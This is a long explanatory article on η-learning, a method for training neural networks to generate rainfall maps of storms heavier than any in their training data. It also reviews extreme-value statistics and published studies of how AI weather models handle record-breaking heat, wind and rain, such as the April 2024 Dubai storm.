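# AI that generates extreme rainfall scenarios beyond its training data

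## Why planners need storms worse than any on record

η-learning is a method for training a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to generate maps of rainfall heavier than any map it learned from. Kai Chang, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it with Themistoklis Sapsis, a professor of mechanical and ocean engineering there. The Greek letter is read "eta", which stands for "e2a", or extreme-event-aware. The intended users are planners, policymakers and insurers, who have to decide what a place should withstand before it has had to withstand it.

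Chang and Sapsis (2025) set out the method in an October 2025 preprint, *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, a month after Chang (2025) submitted an MIT thesis on the same work. Nature Communications published the paper on 20 August 2026, and MIT's news office issued a release by Chu (2026), *Generating scenarios for extreme events, without extreme data*, on 24 August. Press coverage continued in September with a short Croatian item early in the month, Monitor.hr's *Algoritam s MIT-a predviđa ekstremne događaje*, and a French article by Adrien (2026) on 14 September, *Cette IA imagine des pluies extrêmes jamais observées* ("This AI imagines extreme rains never observed").

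The claim is that an algorithm given weather maps from ordinary days, plus statistics on how often very heavy rain occurs, can draw detailed, plausible maps of storms more severe than any in those maps, at a rarity the user chooses. Chu gives a hypothetical example in which the most rain ever measured in New York City is 200 millimetres and a planner wants to see a storm that produces 300. Chang told Chu that for an event expected once in 100 years, the method can produce "thousands of possible realizations". Adrien points out that the aim is to imagine many rare but statistically plausible events, not to predict the next storm.

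### Short records and long odds

In many places, detailed rainfall records cover a few decades, but storms that could overwhelm a dam or drainage system often occur less than once in that time. Hydrologists express this rarity as a return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. A 100-year event has a 1% chance of occurring in any one year. For rain, the return period applies to the amount that falls in a particular place over a set duration. *100 year flood*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS), gives the example of an area with a 1-in-50 chance each year of getting 6.60 inches (168 mm) within 24 hours. That amount is the area's 50-year rainfall for 24 hours, and its 50-year rainfall for one hour would be smaller.

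The term "100-year event" misleads people because it suggests that one comes every 100 years. Such an event has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so the chance of a year without one is 0.99. If the years are independent, the chance of 30 years without one is 0.99^30, or about 0.74, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one. According to another USGS explainer, *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a house in the 100-year floodplain has about a one-in-four chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage.

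The calculation used for a mortgage also gives the chance that a rainfall record includes a rare storm. Chang and Sapsis worked with 25 years of rainfall data. The chance that a record of that length at a given place contains a 100-year event is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, so most such records have no example of the event the planner needs to understand. An even chance would require 69 years of data. For a 500-year event, the chance in a 25-year record is roughly 5%.

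If a 100-year storm does occur in 25 years of data, a simple count makes it look like a 25-year storm, four times as common as it really is. Rare events are also unevenly spaced. In 98 years of flow data from the Embarras River in Illinois, USGS found that the gaps between "10-year" floods ranged from 4 to 28 years and averaged about 10.

Places keep getting heavier rain than any in their own records. On 20 July 2021, the official weather station in Zhengzhou, in central China, measured 201.9 mm in one hour. According to Chinese government figures, the station's previous record for an entire day, set in 1978, was 189.4 mm. An engineer who sized a drain in 2020 for the station's wettest recorded day would have planned for less rain than fell in that hour. In 2017, Hurricane Harvey dropped 60.58 inches (1,539 mm) near Nederland, Texas, according to the US National Hurricane Center, more than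 eight inches above the old national record for a tropical cyclone. Dubai had record rain in April 2024.

### Extrapolating from yearly maxima

Designers can estimate the size of a 100-year storm without waiting for one to occur. In a standard method for extrapolating beyond the record, statisticians keep only the wettest day of each year. *Runs of Extremes of Observables on Dynamical Systems and Applications* (2023) gives an example in which a century of daily readings, or 36,500 numbers, yields only 100 yearly maxima. A 25-year record would yield 25.

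The next step is to fit a smooth probability distribution to those maxima and read off the wanted value as a quantile, the level below which a given share of cases falls. The 100-year rainfall, for example, is the level that 99% of yearly maxima stay under. More generally, *Detected changes in precipitation extremes at their native scales* (2019) defines the r-year rainfall as the upper 1 − 1/r quantile of the yearly maximum. These rare, very large values lie in the tail of the distribution, where a short record has few points or none.

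The usual choice of curve is the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, a family with three adjustable parameters. The location sets where the yearly maxima cluster, so it is close to the worst day of an ordinary year. The scale sets how widely the maxima vary from year to year. The shape sets how quickly the odds fall as the maxima become more extreme. A theorem supports using this family. Under fairly broad conditions, the distribution of the maximum of a batch of readings approaches a GEV as the batch grows, whatever the distribution of the individual readings, much as averages approach a bell curve. *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012) identifies one necessary condition, which is that the source of the readings stays the same over time. A warming climate makes that condition harder to meet.

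Write μ for the location, σ for the scale and ξ for the shape. The rainfall with a return period of T years is then

$$z_T = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(\left[-\ln\left(1-\tfrac{1}{T}\right)\right]^{-\xi} - 1\right)$$

For large T the square bracket is very nearly 1/T, so the whole expression grows roughly like T raised to the power ξ. With a positive shape the tail is heavy, and each step up in rarity adds more rain than the step before. With a shape of zero, a special case that has its own name, the Gumbel distribution, each tenfold step in rarity adds about the same amount. With a negative shape there is a ceiling that rain can never pass. (Some official documents, including the American one described below, write the shape with the opposite sign.)

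A worked case shows how much hangs on that one parameter. Take an imaginary gauge with a location of 60 mm and a scale of 20 mm, and vary only the shape:

| Return period | Shape 0 | Shape 0.1 | Shape 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 105 mm | 110 mm | 117 mm |
| 100 years | 152 mm | 177 mm | 211 mm |
| 1,000 years | 198 mm | 259 mm | 358 mm |

The three curves are within 12 mm of one another at a return period of ten years, but at 1,000 years the largest estimate is nearly double the smallest. A 25-year record mostly covers short return periods, where the curves almost agree, so it contains very little information for choosing between them.

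Researchers have measured the size of this problem in simulated climates, which can supply as many years of data as they need. In *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model*, a study of a simplified atmosphere, the uncertainty in the tail's shape reached six times the estimate when the fit used 50 yearly maxima. With 1,000 maxima it stayed at or below 21% of the estimate. In one case the 50-year sample implied a tail with no upper limit, although the system physically has one. The study's rule of thumb is that n yearly maxima do not safely support estimates for return periods longer than n years. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) cut very long simulations into short pieces. The estimates from the pieces centred on the right answer but scattered widely around it, and with 20-year pieces the errors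 were about as big as the changes the researchers were trying to detect. Neither study is about rain, but the statistical problem is the same.

Engineers have often assumed that extreme rainfall follows the Gumbel form, shown in the left-hand column of the table, but *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* cites several authors who found that this form underestimates extreme rain.

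Government practice has adapted to these problems. Perica, Hanrahan and colleagues (2025), in *NOAA Atlas 15 Pilot Technical Report*, describe how the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) is revising the rainfall estimates it publishes for the whole country, starting with a trial in Montana. To compensate for short records, they also use data from stations within 160 km when fitting each station, giving less weight to those that are distant, at a different elevation or behind a ridge. They let the distribution's location and scale vary with global temperature but hold its shape constant through time, because the shape is so sensitive to outliers. They publish a 90% confidence interval with every estimate.

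Those intervals can be wide. For the 1% flood on the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS gives a 90% range of 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second. The top of the range is about 1.5 times the bottom, even though the river has a gauge.

### A number at a gauge and a map of a storm

Even a perfect extrapolation gives the planner only an amount of rain at a point, such as the 24-hour total with a 1% chance each year. That is enough to size a roof gutter, but it is much less useful for a river basin or a city, where the damage depends on how much water arrives in total and where it goes.

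Two storms that both peak at 300 mm can deliver very different amounts of water. A storm that drops 300 mm over 10 square kilometres delivers 3 million cubic metres, while one that drops it over 1,000 square kilometres delivers 300 million. A gauge under the centre of each storm would record the same depth. USGS notes that rain measured at one gauge has very probably not fallen evenly over the whole basin, and that parts of the basin may stay dry in an intense local storm. This is one reason a 100-year storm does not always cause a 100-year flood. The wetness of the soil beforehand and the size of the basin also matter. Half an hour of 100-year rain affects a stream that drains one square mile far more than one that drains 50.

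Official rainfall estimates come as maps, but these maps describe each location separately rather than a single storm. Perica and colleagues, for example, give values for Montana on a grid with cells less than a kilometre across. On a map of 100-year rainfall, each cell holds the amount that has a 1% yearly chance in that cell, and no ordinary storm would deliver that amount to every cell on the same day. Using the entire map as input to a flood model would therefore simulate something far rarer than a 100-year event, and we couldn't tell how much rarer from the map alone.

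Extrapolating a curve that has no spatial information can't show where the heaviest rain would fall, how widely rain would spread around it, or how sharply it would taper off. City planners would want these details, Chu writes, to check how their infrastructure would hold up and decide what to strengthen. Sapsis told her that the team is trying to produce maps of such worst cases. Those maps have to come from a model that has learned how rain is distributed over land.

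### Gridded weather, coarse and fine

Rain gauges stand at scattered points, so their readings leave gaps on a map. Researchers who want a complete map for every day usually turn to a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid. To make one, a weather centre runs a physical model of the atmosphere over past decades and keeps correcting it with the observations available for each moment. The result covers the whole grid every hour, but it is partly a product of the model. The rain in a given cell is generally an estimate of what fell across the whole cell, and a gauge inside it may have caught much more. Chang and Sapsis took their 25 years of rainfall data, 1999 to 2023, from a reanalysis called ERA5-Land.

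According to Perica and colleagues, the global models used to project future climate generally produce data on grid cells 50 to 250 km across. Averaging over such a large area hides cloudbursts. If 300 mm falls on a tenth of a cell and the rest stays dry, the cell reads 30 mm, which looks like an ordinary wet day. Turning a coarse map into a detailed one is called downscaling, and there are two main ways to do it. Dynamical downscaling runs a second, finer physical model over the region of interest. It can represent effects such as the rain that falls when wind rises over a mountain range, but it takes a lot of computing. Statistical downscaling takes much less. It compares coarse and detailed maps for days when both exist, learns the relationship between them and applies it to days when only the coarse map is available.

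The statistical route is difficult because a coarse map does not determine the detailed one. A cell with 30 mm of rain could contain a violent storm in one corner or steady drizzle throughout. The surrounding cells and terrain narrow the possibilities but don't eliminate the uncertainty. Coarse simulations also typically span much longer periods than detailed observations do, as Chang and Sapsis note, so there may be decades of coarse maps and only a short run of detailed ones to learn from.

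Neural networks are one tool for learning that relationship. A neural network is a very long formula that turns a coarse map into a detailed one, using adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training improves them using pairs of maps, one coarse and one detailed, that show the same day's rain. For each pair, the computer compares the network's output with the true detailed map, squares the error in every cell and takes the average. Squaring makes large errors count disproportionately, since an error of 2 mm counts as 4 and an error of 12 mm counts as 144. The computer then calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the average, and shifts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times.

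When the average error stops falling, training ends and the weights stay fixed. The network can then turn the coarse map of a day outside its examples into a detailed one, and it has a good chance of doing this well if the day resembles those examples. It will still produce a map for a day unlike any of them, because the formula accepts any input, but training hasn't tested the formula on such days. The examples come from the same short archives that make statisticians' estimates of the tail uncertain. Pedram Hassanzadeh of the University of Chicago, speaking to Nature about AI weather models in general, described the mismatch as perhaps 40 years of training data for an extreme that comes once in 1,000 years.

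## Why models trained on ordinary weather underestimate record rain

A network trained on ordinary days can reproduce those days closely and still be badly wrong about a record storm. Chang and Sapsis prove a version of this for any model whose errors are largest where it had no training examples. When other researchers tested AI weather models on record events, many forecasts underestimated the records, but in April 2024 one model predicted far more rain around Dubai than its training data contained for that region.

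### How likely the examples are to contain no extreme

Chang and Sapsis first work out the chance that a set of training examples contains no extreme at all. Let δ be an upper limit on the probability that a given day is extreme, meaning that the highest value on its detailed rain map reaches a chosen threshold. The probability that n independent days are all ordinary is then at least (1 − δ)ⁿ, and this is no smaller than p as long as

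$$n \le \frac{\log p}{\log(1-\delta)}$$

For a day so wet that it comes once in 100 years on average, δ is about 1/36,525, because a century has 36,525 days. With p = 0.99, the formula gives a limit of 367 days, so a training set of that many independent days has a 99% chance of containing no such day. With p = 0.9, the limit is 3,848 days, about ten and a half years.

Real days are not independent, since a wet spell can last a week. Chang and Sapsis therefore use a cruder bound. The chance that at least one day is extreme can't exceed n times δ, no matter how the days depend on one another. So if n ≤ (1 − p)/δ, the probability that the examples contain no extreme is at least p. For the 100-year day and 99% confidence, that gives 365 days instead of 367.

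### Accurate on ordinary days, wrong on extreme ones

The theorem applies to what Chang and Sapsis call a "data-consistent estimator", which is roughly a model that is accurate where data are plentiful and wrong where there are none. They have in mind networks trained in the usual way, to minimise the average error on the training examples.

To make the definition exact, let x be a coarse map, y(x) the true highest rainfall on the matching detailed map, and ŷ(x) the highest rainfall on the map that the model produces. Let E be the set of coarse maps whose true detailed maps are extreme, and let μ be the distribution of coarse maps, which says how often each kind occurs. If the training examples include nothing from E, a data-consistent model satisfies

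$$\left|\int_{\text{outside }E}(y-\hat y)\,d\mu\right| \;\le\; C\left|\int_{E}(y-\hat y)\,d\mu\right|, \qquad C<1$$

The left integral is the net error that ordinary days contribute to the model's long-run average, with overestimates cancelling underestimates. The right integral is the contribution of extreme days. The condition therefore requires extreme days to contribute more than ordinary days, even though they are very rare.

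Theorem 4 in the paper compares the true distribution of the daily highest rainfall with the distribution that the model produces from the same coarse maps. It measures the gap by the Wasserstein distance, W₁, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For rainfall, this distance is in millimetres. When n is within the limit given above, then with probability at least p,

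$$W_1 \;\ge\; (1-C)\left|\int_E (y-\hat y)\,d\mu\right|$$

The proof uses the fact that moving probability by an average of 1 mm can't shift a distribution's mean by more than 1 mm, so the Wasserstein distance is at least as large as the difference between the two means. That difference is the net error on ordinary days plus the net error on extreme days. If the two errors have opposite signs, they partly cancel, but by definition the ordinary days can cancel at most a share C of the extreme days' error, so at least 1 − C of it remains.

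Chang and Sapsis give a one-dimensional example that makes this easier to picture. The input is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The true answer follows a straight line until 1 − δ, and from there to the end a bump rises above the line:

$$y(x) = ax + b + M\left(\frac{x-(1-\delta)}{\delta}\right)^{r}, \qquad x \ge 1-\delta$$

M is the height of the bump at the far end, and r ≥ 2 sets how gently the bump begins. If all the examples come from before the bump, they lie exactly on a line. Two different points are enough to fit that line, and the fit is perfect everywhere except under the bump, where the net error is Mδ/(r + 1).

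If a bump with r = 2 reaches 300 mm over the last hundredth of the range, the fitted line is 300 mm too low at the far end and 100 mm too low on average across the bump, but only 1 mm too low on average over the whole range. A test on new points from the ordinary stretch would find no error. In this case C is zero and, by the theorem, the Wasserstein distance is at least 1 mm. If the line also had an average error of 0.1 mm on the ordinary stretch, C would be at most about 0.1 and this lower bound would fall to about 0.9 mm.

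The title of Theorem 4, "Fundamental Limitation of Data Scarcity", is stronger than the result. Chang and Sapsis assume in the definition that the model does worse where it has no data, and the theorem derives the consequences for the model's statistics. They don't show that any particular neural network meets the definition, and they compute C only for simple cases like the line.

The condition also becomes harder to meet as the event becomes rarer. Suppose a model underestimates every 100-year day by 200 mm. Those days add 200/36,525, or about 0.005 mm, to its average error, so a net bias of a hundredth of a millimetre on ordinary days would break the condition. The guaranteed gap is equally small, and Chang and Sapsis note that a slight difference in Wasserstein distance can accompany a large discrepancy in the tail.

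The theorem also doesn't establish whether the model's predictions will be too high or too low. If the hidden bump pointed downwards, the straight line would be too high. The tendency to predict too little rain has further causes in how networks train.

### Averages and blurred storms

A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a coarse map is consistent with two rainfall totals in a certain cell, 300 mm with a one-in-ten chance and 20 mm with a nine-in-ten chance. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 48 mm, which is wrong in both cases. Adding more 300 mm storms to the training data in the same proportion wouldn't change that prediction. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that the muted extremes in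 many AI forecasts follow directly from this choice of target and don't by themselves indicate a poor model.

Uncertainty about where a storm will hit has a similar effect. Suppose 100 mm falls in one cell and nothing falls in the next. A forecast with the right amount in the wrong cell has a squared error of 10,000 in each cell, or 20,000 in total. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts as an error both where it fell and where it was forecast. A forecast of no rain anywhere has a total error of 10,000, and a forecast of 50 mm in both cells has a total of 5,000, so a network trained on squared error learns to spread the rain out.

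Neural networks also tend to learn broad patterns more readily than fine ones, which is called spectral bias. A rainfall map can be described as a sum of long waves, which form the overall shape of a weather system, and short waves, which form the sharp core of a storm. A network with spectral bias gets the long waves about right but makes the short ones too weak, which lowers the peak rainfall it predicts.

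Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, trace this bias to the training process. The bias depends on the error measure and on the activation function, the simple formula that each unit of the network applies to its input. Developers also often train weather models on forecasts several days ahead, when small features of the weather are no longer predictable, so the network can lower its error by suppressing those features. This affects rain more than wind because so much rain falls intensely over small areas.

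A forecast may therefore be too low because of averaging, spectral bias or a lack of examples, and a single missed storm isn't enough to tell which.

### Records in heat, cold and wind

AI weather models are typically trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, and each new year brings local records that those decades did not contain. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used such records to test three AI models, GraphCast (Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and FuXi (Fudan University). They compared these with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which solves physical equations for the atmosphere.

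A 2020 value counted as a record if it exceeded the highest temperature or wind speed, or fell below the lowest temperature, in the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2017 for the same land grid cell and calendar month. The comparison excluded Antarctica. The year had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Some of these records came from the same event, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

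Over the whole year, all three AI models beat HRES on wind at nearly every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks), and GraphCast and FuXi beat it on temperature at most lead times. But on record-breaking events alone, HRES had the smaller error at almost every lead time, with the widest margin in short-range forecasts. The ranking was the same in 2018.

The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behaved as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data. Zhang calls this "an implicit ceiling" in AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*. Although the release begins by mentioning torrential rainfall, the study did not test rain because ERA5's rainfall has large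 regional biases and depends heavily on grid resolution.

Two papers from October 2026 change how these results should be read. One of them, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examines a weakness in the main comparison. If researchers score forecasts only when a record occurred, false alarms are not penalised and a model can score better by predicting extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues had already recognised this problem and run other checks, and HRES still performed better, including when they looked only at cases in which both HRES and GraphCast predicted a record.

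Biegert and colleagues counted misses and false alarms separately in forecasts for 2022, replacing FuXi with Microsoft's Aurora. The false-alarm columns below give the share of predicted records that did not occur.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
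| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

HRES predicted about 1.5 heat records for every one that occurred, while the AI models predicted between 0.37 and 0.60. HRES ranked first on a score that ignores false alarms, but the AI models did better at longer lead times on a score that counts false alarms and can penalise them three times as heavily as misses. Biegert and colleagues found only small differences in how well the models' forecasts distinguished more extreme outcomes from less extreme ones. The AI forecasts contained roughly as much information about records as the HRES forecasts, but their values were too low, which would be a problem for someone who needs to know how high the water could rise.

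Wessel and colleagues reduced the effect of averaging by testing AI models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. They compared two Google DeepMind models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's 50 physics-based forecasts, again for 2022 but only for heat. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures exceeded all 50 physics-based forecasts, while only 9–17% exceeded every WeatherNext 2 forecast and 11–21% exceeded every WeatherGen forecast. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the AI models still scored better on overall measures of forecast skill for extremes.

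The result depends partly on which dataset the forecasts are judged against. ERA5 had about 623,000 record cases in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis had about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis, the AI models clearly beat the physics-based forecasts. When they used ERA5, the AI models' lead was inconsistent, and the physics-based forecasts did better in some comparisons. The AI models also did better against readings from 5,778 weather stations, though even they missed about half of the station records entirely.

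Forecasting an average therefore seems to cause at least part of the ceiling that Zhang and colleagues observed. According to Physics World, the Geneva and Karlsruhe team is now evaluating models that produce a range of forecasts. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out a limit on how far AI models can go beyond their training data, and they leave the question open for extreme rain.

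Both studies also define records locally. The heatwave of July 2022 broke the 1979–2017 record in London, but a model trained on the whole globe has examples of much hotter days elsewhere. Similarly, the storm that flooded Dubai set a local record, but the global training data include heavier rain in other places.

### The Dubai storm of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, according to ERA5, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a 100 km by 100 km area around Dubai. The highest 12-hour average for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 mm. Some spots near the city received more than 100 mm, which is more than Dubai usually gets in a year. The floods killed five people and caused about $3 billion in insured losses.

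Sun and colleagues call the storm a regional "gray swan", an extreme that is physically possible but absent from the training data for its region. Hassanzadeh, who described the problem of the 1,000-year event to Nature, is a co-author. The team examined forecasts from GraphCast and FuXi, the only two trained AI weather models then available to them that predicted rain directly.

Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm, close to the 60 mm in ERA5, although its total for the whole storm was about 15% too low. Eight days ahead, it got the weather pattern and timing about right. Sun and colleagues describe that forecast as accurate, but its peak of roughly 41 mm was about a third below the ERA5 value. It was still well above 33 mm, the highest local value in training, so that value was not a firm ceiling.

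FuXi also predicted a storm at the right time and place. Its five-day forecast peaked at only about 25 mm, while its one-day forecast reached 44 mm. The storm was absent from the training data in both cases, so a lack of examples can't explain the difference. Sun and colleagues attribute most of it to spectral bias. In forecasts throughout April 2024, both GraphCast and FuXi made small-scale rain features too weak. The problem grew only slightly with lead time in GraphCast, but in FuXi it became severe, and by day ten even the large-scale features were too weak. The researchers suggest that FuXi's developers increased the blurring by tuning it to keep its average error low at long range.

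Sun and colleagues' comparison is a limited test of real rainfall because it judged both models against ERA5, their training dataset, which can miss the highest totals that gauges record. ECMWF reported that its physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly accurately. The case shows that an AI model can exceed the local record in its training data, but not that AI predicted this storm better than the physics-based model.

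### Extrapolation and translocation

Sun and colleagues consider two explanations for GraphCast's success. One is extrapolation, in which the model learns from weaker storms around Dubai and extends the pattern to a stronger one. The other is translocation, in which it learns from storms elsewhere that were at least as strong and worked in the same way.

Translocation requires such storms in the training data, so the researchers looked for them. The Dubai rain came from an extratropical cyclone, a low-pressure system that forms outside the tropics where warm and cold air meet. The researchers tracked similar systems in ERA5 between 20° and 50° north, excluded any near a known tropical cyclone, and kept those from November to April that brought more than 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. They found many, and the wettest produced 126 mm.

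Neither the southerly wind nor the humidity behind the rain around Dubai was unprecedented on its own, but together they carried more moisture north than in any example in the local training data. Similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had combined wind and humidity just as strongly.

The team then checked whether GraphCast draws on distant information by calculating how much a small change at each point of the input map would alter the rain forecast for Dubai six hours later. Nearby points mattered most, but points as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific had some influence. Sun and colleagues take this as support for translocation, but the evidence is indirect. Translocation is about which past storms shaped the network's weights, and the calculation shows only which parts of the current weather affect a forecast. GraphCast applies the same learned formulas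 at every point on the globe, so a storm near Japan could improve its forecasts for Dubai even if each forecast used only local input. Even sound travels only about 6,500 km in six hours, and Sun and colleagues warn that very distant connections may be spurious.

To look for extrapolation, Sun and colleagues examined the five wettest storms of the same type in the Northern Hemisphere band from 2020 to 2023, each of which peaked at about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts for these storms peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. For one that hit Florida in December 2023, the peak was 90 mm in ERA5 and less than 60 mm in GraphCast's forecast. GraphCast underestimated these storms even though its training data contained wetter ones. The researchers conclude that extrapolation from weaker storms is not a plausible explanation for the Dubai forecast.

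That reasoning is suggestive but indirect, because none of the five storms was beyond the range of the training data. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that blurring alone could have lowered the peaks and hidden some ability to extrapolate.

Their best evidence comes from an earlier experiment, in which several of the same researchers changed the training data of another AI weather model, FourCastNet. When they removed all hurricanes and other tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, on a scale of 1 to 5, the retrained model could not forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed those cyclones from only the Atlantic or only the Pacific, the model kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that ocean, evidently because it had learned from strong storms in the other. Repeating this with GraphCast would have meant retraining it from scratch, which was too expensive, so translocation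 remains an inference for Dubai.

*Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?* (Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues, 2026), an abstract for a talk on 10 September, describes a Belgian team's design for a similar experiment with rain. The team trains two networks on a physics-based climate simulation of Western Europe with a 4 km grid, one on the full simulation and the other on a version that masks the heaviest rain. They then compare the return levels from both networks with those from the simulation, for durations from an hour to several days. If the masking covers the whole region, the second network has no stronger storms nearby to learn from and can match the simulation's extremes only by extrapolating. The abstract does not report results.

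### Unseen in one place and unseen anywhere

The Dubai forecast is compatible with the missed records because the 60 mm around Dubai was new to that region but ordinary among storms of its kind across the hemisphere. If the model treats different places alike, storms elsewhere provide examples from the extreme set in Theorem 4, so the theorem's condition that the training data contain no extremes does not hold.

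A model trained on more extreme events in other regions can still underestimate a local record. The AI models underestimated many of the local heat records that Zhang and colleagues studied, even though hotter temperatures had often occurred elsewhere. Averaging probably accounts for part of that shortfall, and examples from other regions don't remove its effect. A network may also learn little about a winter storm over New York from a hurricane that drops 300 mm of rain on Texas, because the two produce rain in different ways.

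A model has no example to learn from when a storm is stronger than any of its kind in the entire training set. The evidence for this case is more limited, and the clearest result comes from tropical cyclones rather than rainfall. FourCastNet failed on Category 5 storms when its training data contained no strong storms from any ocean. Unless a network can extrapolate, information about such a storm has to come from outside its training maps. η-learning takes it from statistics on how often extremes occur.

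## How η-learning is trained to produce extremes

Ordinary training scores a network only on days when a coarse map is paired with a detailed one. η-learning keeps that score and adds a penalty that needs no detailed maps. The penalty compares the rainfall peaks the network produces from a much longer run of coarse maps with statistics on how high such peaks should be and how often they should occur. If those statistics include peaks higher than any in the training pairs, the network can lower the penalty only by producing such peaks from some of the coarse maps.

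### From a coarse map to one number

Chang and Sapsis describe the problem as a chain with two steps:

$$x \;\longmapsto\; u(x) \;\longmapsto\; g(u(x))$$

The coarse map is x, the true detailed map of the same day is u(x), and g is the observable, which reduces a detailed map to one number. In the rainfall experiments, a coarse map has 8 by 16 cells, a detailed map has 80 by 160, and g returns the highest value among the 12,800 detailed cells. The network φ takes the place of u. It produces a detailed map φ(x) from x, and g(φ(x)) is the highest value in that map.

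Other observables would also work, such as the map's average or a measure of its energy. Reducing each map to one number discards nearly all of its information but makes the statistics manageable. A planner may have good reason to specify how often the peak should exceed 200 mm, even with almost no basis for describing how 12,800 cells should vary together.

The method needs a small set of training pairs, a much larger set of coarse maps, and a reference distribution for the observable, ν₀. The main rainfall experiment used 180 pairs and 9,044 coarse maps. Unlike ordinary training, η-learning can use coarse maps that have no detailed partner, because its penalty requires only the peak that the network produces from each map.

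### The loss

The quantity that training tries to lower is called the loss. For η-learning it is

$$L(\phi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \phi(x_i)-u_i\rVert^2\;+\;\lambda\, W_1\big((g\circ\phi)_{\#}\mu,\;\nu_0\big)$$

The sum on the left is the pair error, the average squared error on the n training pairs. The expression (g∘φ)<sub>#</sub>μ is the distribution of peaks we get by drawing coarse maps at their natural frequencies μ, running each through the network, and recording the peak. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between that distribution and the reference. The positive number λ sets the weight of this Wasserstein penalty relative to the pair error, and setting it to zero would recover the baseline model.

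Chang and Sapsis also give a shorter version for users who want only the size of the peak. The network then predicts that number directly, without producing a map.

Researchers who want a rainfall network to do better on heavy rain more often change the weights inside the pair error, so that mistakes on very wet examples count more. According to *Deep learning techniques for extreme rainfall prediction*, a review of the field, this is still the most widely adopted strategy for rare rainfall. It helps when the training examples include a few extremes, but if they include none, giving extreme days more weight changes nothing.

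### Comparing two sets of peaks

The Wasserstein distance is also called the earth mover's distance, because one distribution can be pictured as a heap of soil to be shovelled into the shape of the other. *Surrogate-Assisted Framework for SI-Compliant Interconnect Design Optimization Using the Earth Mover's Distance* (2026) traces the idea to Kantorovich's theory of optimal transport and credits Vallender (1974) with an explicit formula for distributions of a single variable.

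Finding the cheapest way to move probability is a hard problem in general, but for single numbers there is a shortcut. Match each quantile of one distribution with the same quantile of the other, and average the gaps:

$$W_1=\int_0^1 \left|F_{\text{model}}^{-1}(q)-F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(q)\right|dq$$

where F⁻¹(q) is the quantile at level q, so that F⁻¹(0.99) is the peak that 99% of days stay under. With two lists of equal length the recipe is simpler still, as *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) shows. Sort both lists, pair them off in order and take the average difference.

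Suppose a network produces peaks of 35, 80, 10, 50 and 20 mm on five days, and the reference values are 12, 20, 40, 70 and 150 mm. All ten numbers are invented. Sorted, they line up like this:

| Rank | Network's peak | Reference value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 mm | 12 mm | 2 mm |
| Second | 20 mm | 20 mm | 0 mm |
| Third | 35 mm | 40 mm | 5 mm |
| Fourth | 50 mm | 70 mm | 20 mm |
| Highest | 80 mm | 150 mm | 70 mm |

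The gaps add up to 97 mm, so the distance is 97/5, or 19.4 mm. The wettest day alone supplies 70 of the 97.

No pairing gives a smaller total gap than matching by rank. Matching the 50 mm day with 150 mm and the 80 mm day with 70 mm, for example, would raise the total of those two gaps from 90 mm to 110 mm. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) sets out the general proof that the average gap in any pairing is at least the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, and that matching by rank gives exactly that area.

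The calculation doesn't use the dates of the five days, so shuffling the days would leave the distance at 19.4 mm. The distance would also stay the same if every storm moved to the other side of the map.

The penalty pushes equally hard on large and small gaps. Raising the highest peak by 1 mm lowers the distance by 0.2 mm, and so does raising the fourth-ranked peak by 1 mm. The 70 mm gap therefore takes longer to close. Squared error would push harder on larger errors.

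### Why the Wasserstein distance

Statisticians have other ways to measure how far apart two distributions are. A very common one in machine learning is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Divide the possible peaks into ranges, and let r<sub>k</sub> be the share of days that the reference puts in range k and m<sub>k</sub> the share that the network puts there. The divergence is then

$$\sum_k r_k \ln\frac{r_k}{m_k}$$

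The logarithm measures the disagreement about each range, and the reference's probability for that range weights it. That probability is tiny in the tail, so a serious disagreement about extremes adds very little to the total, as Chang and Sapsis point out.

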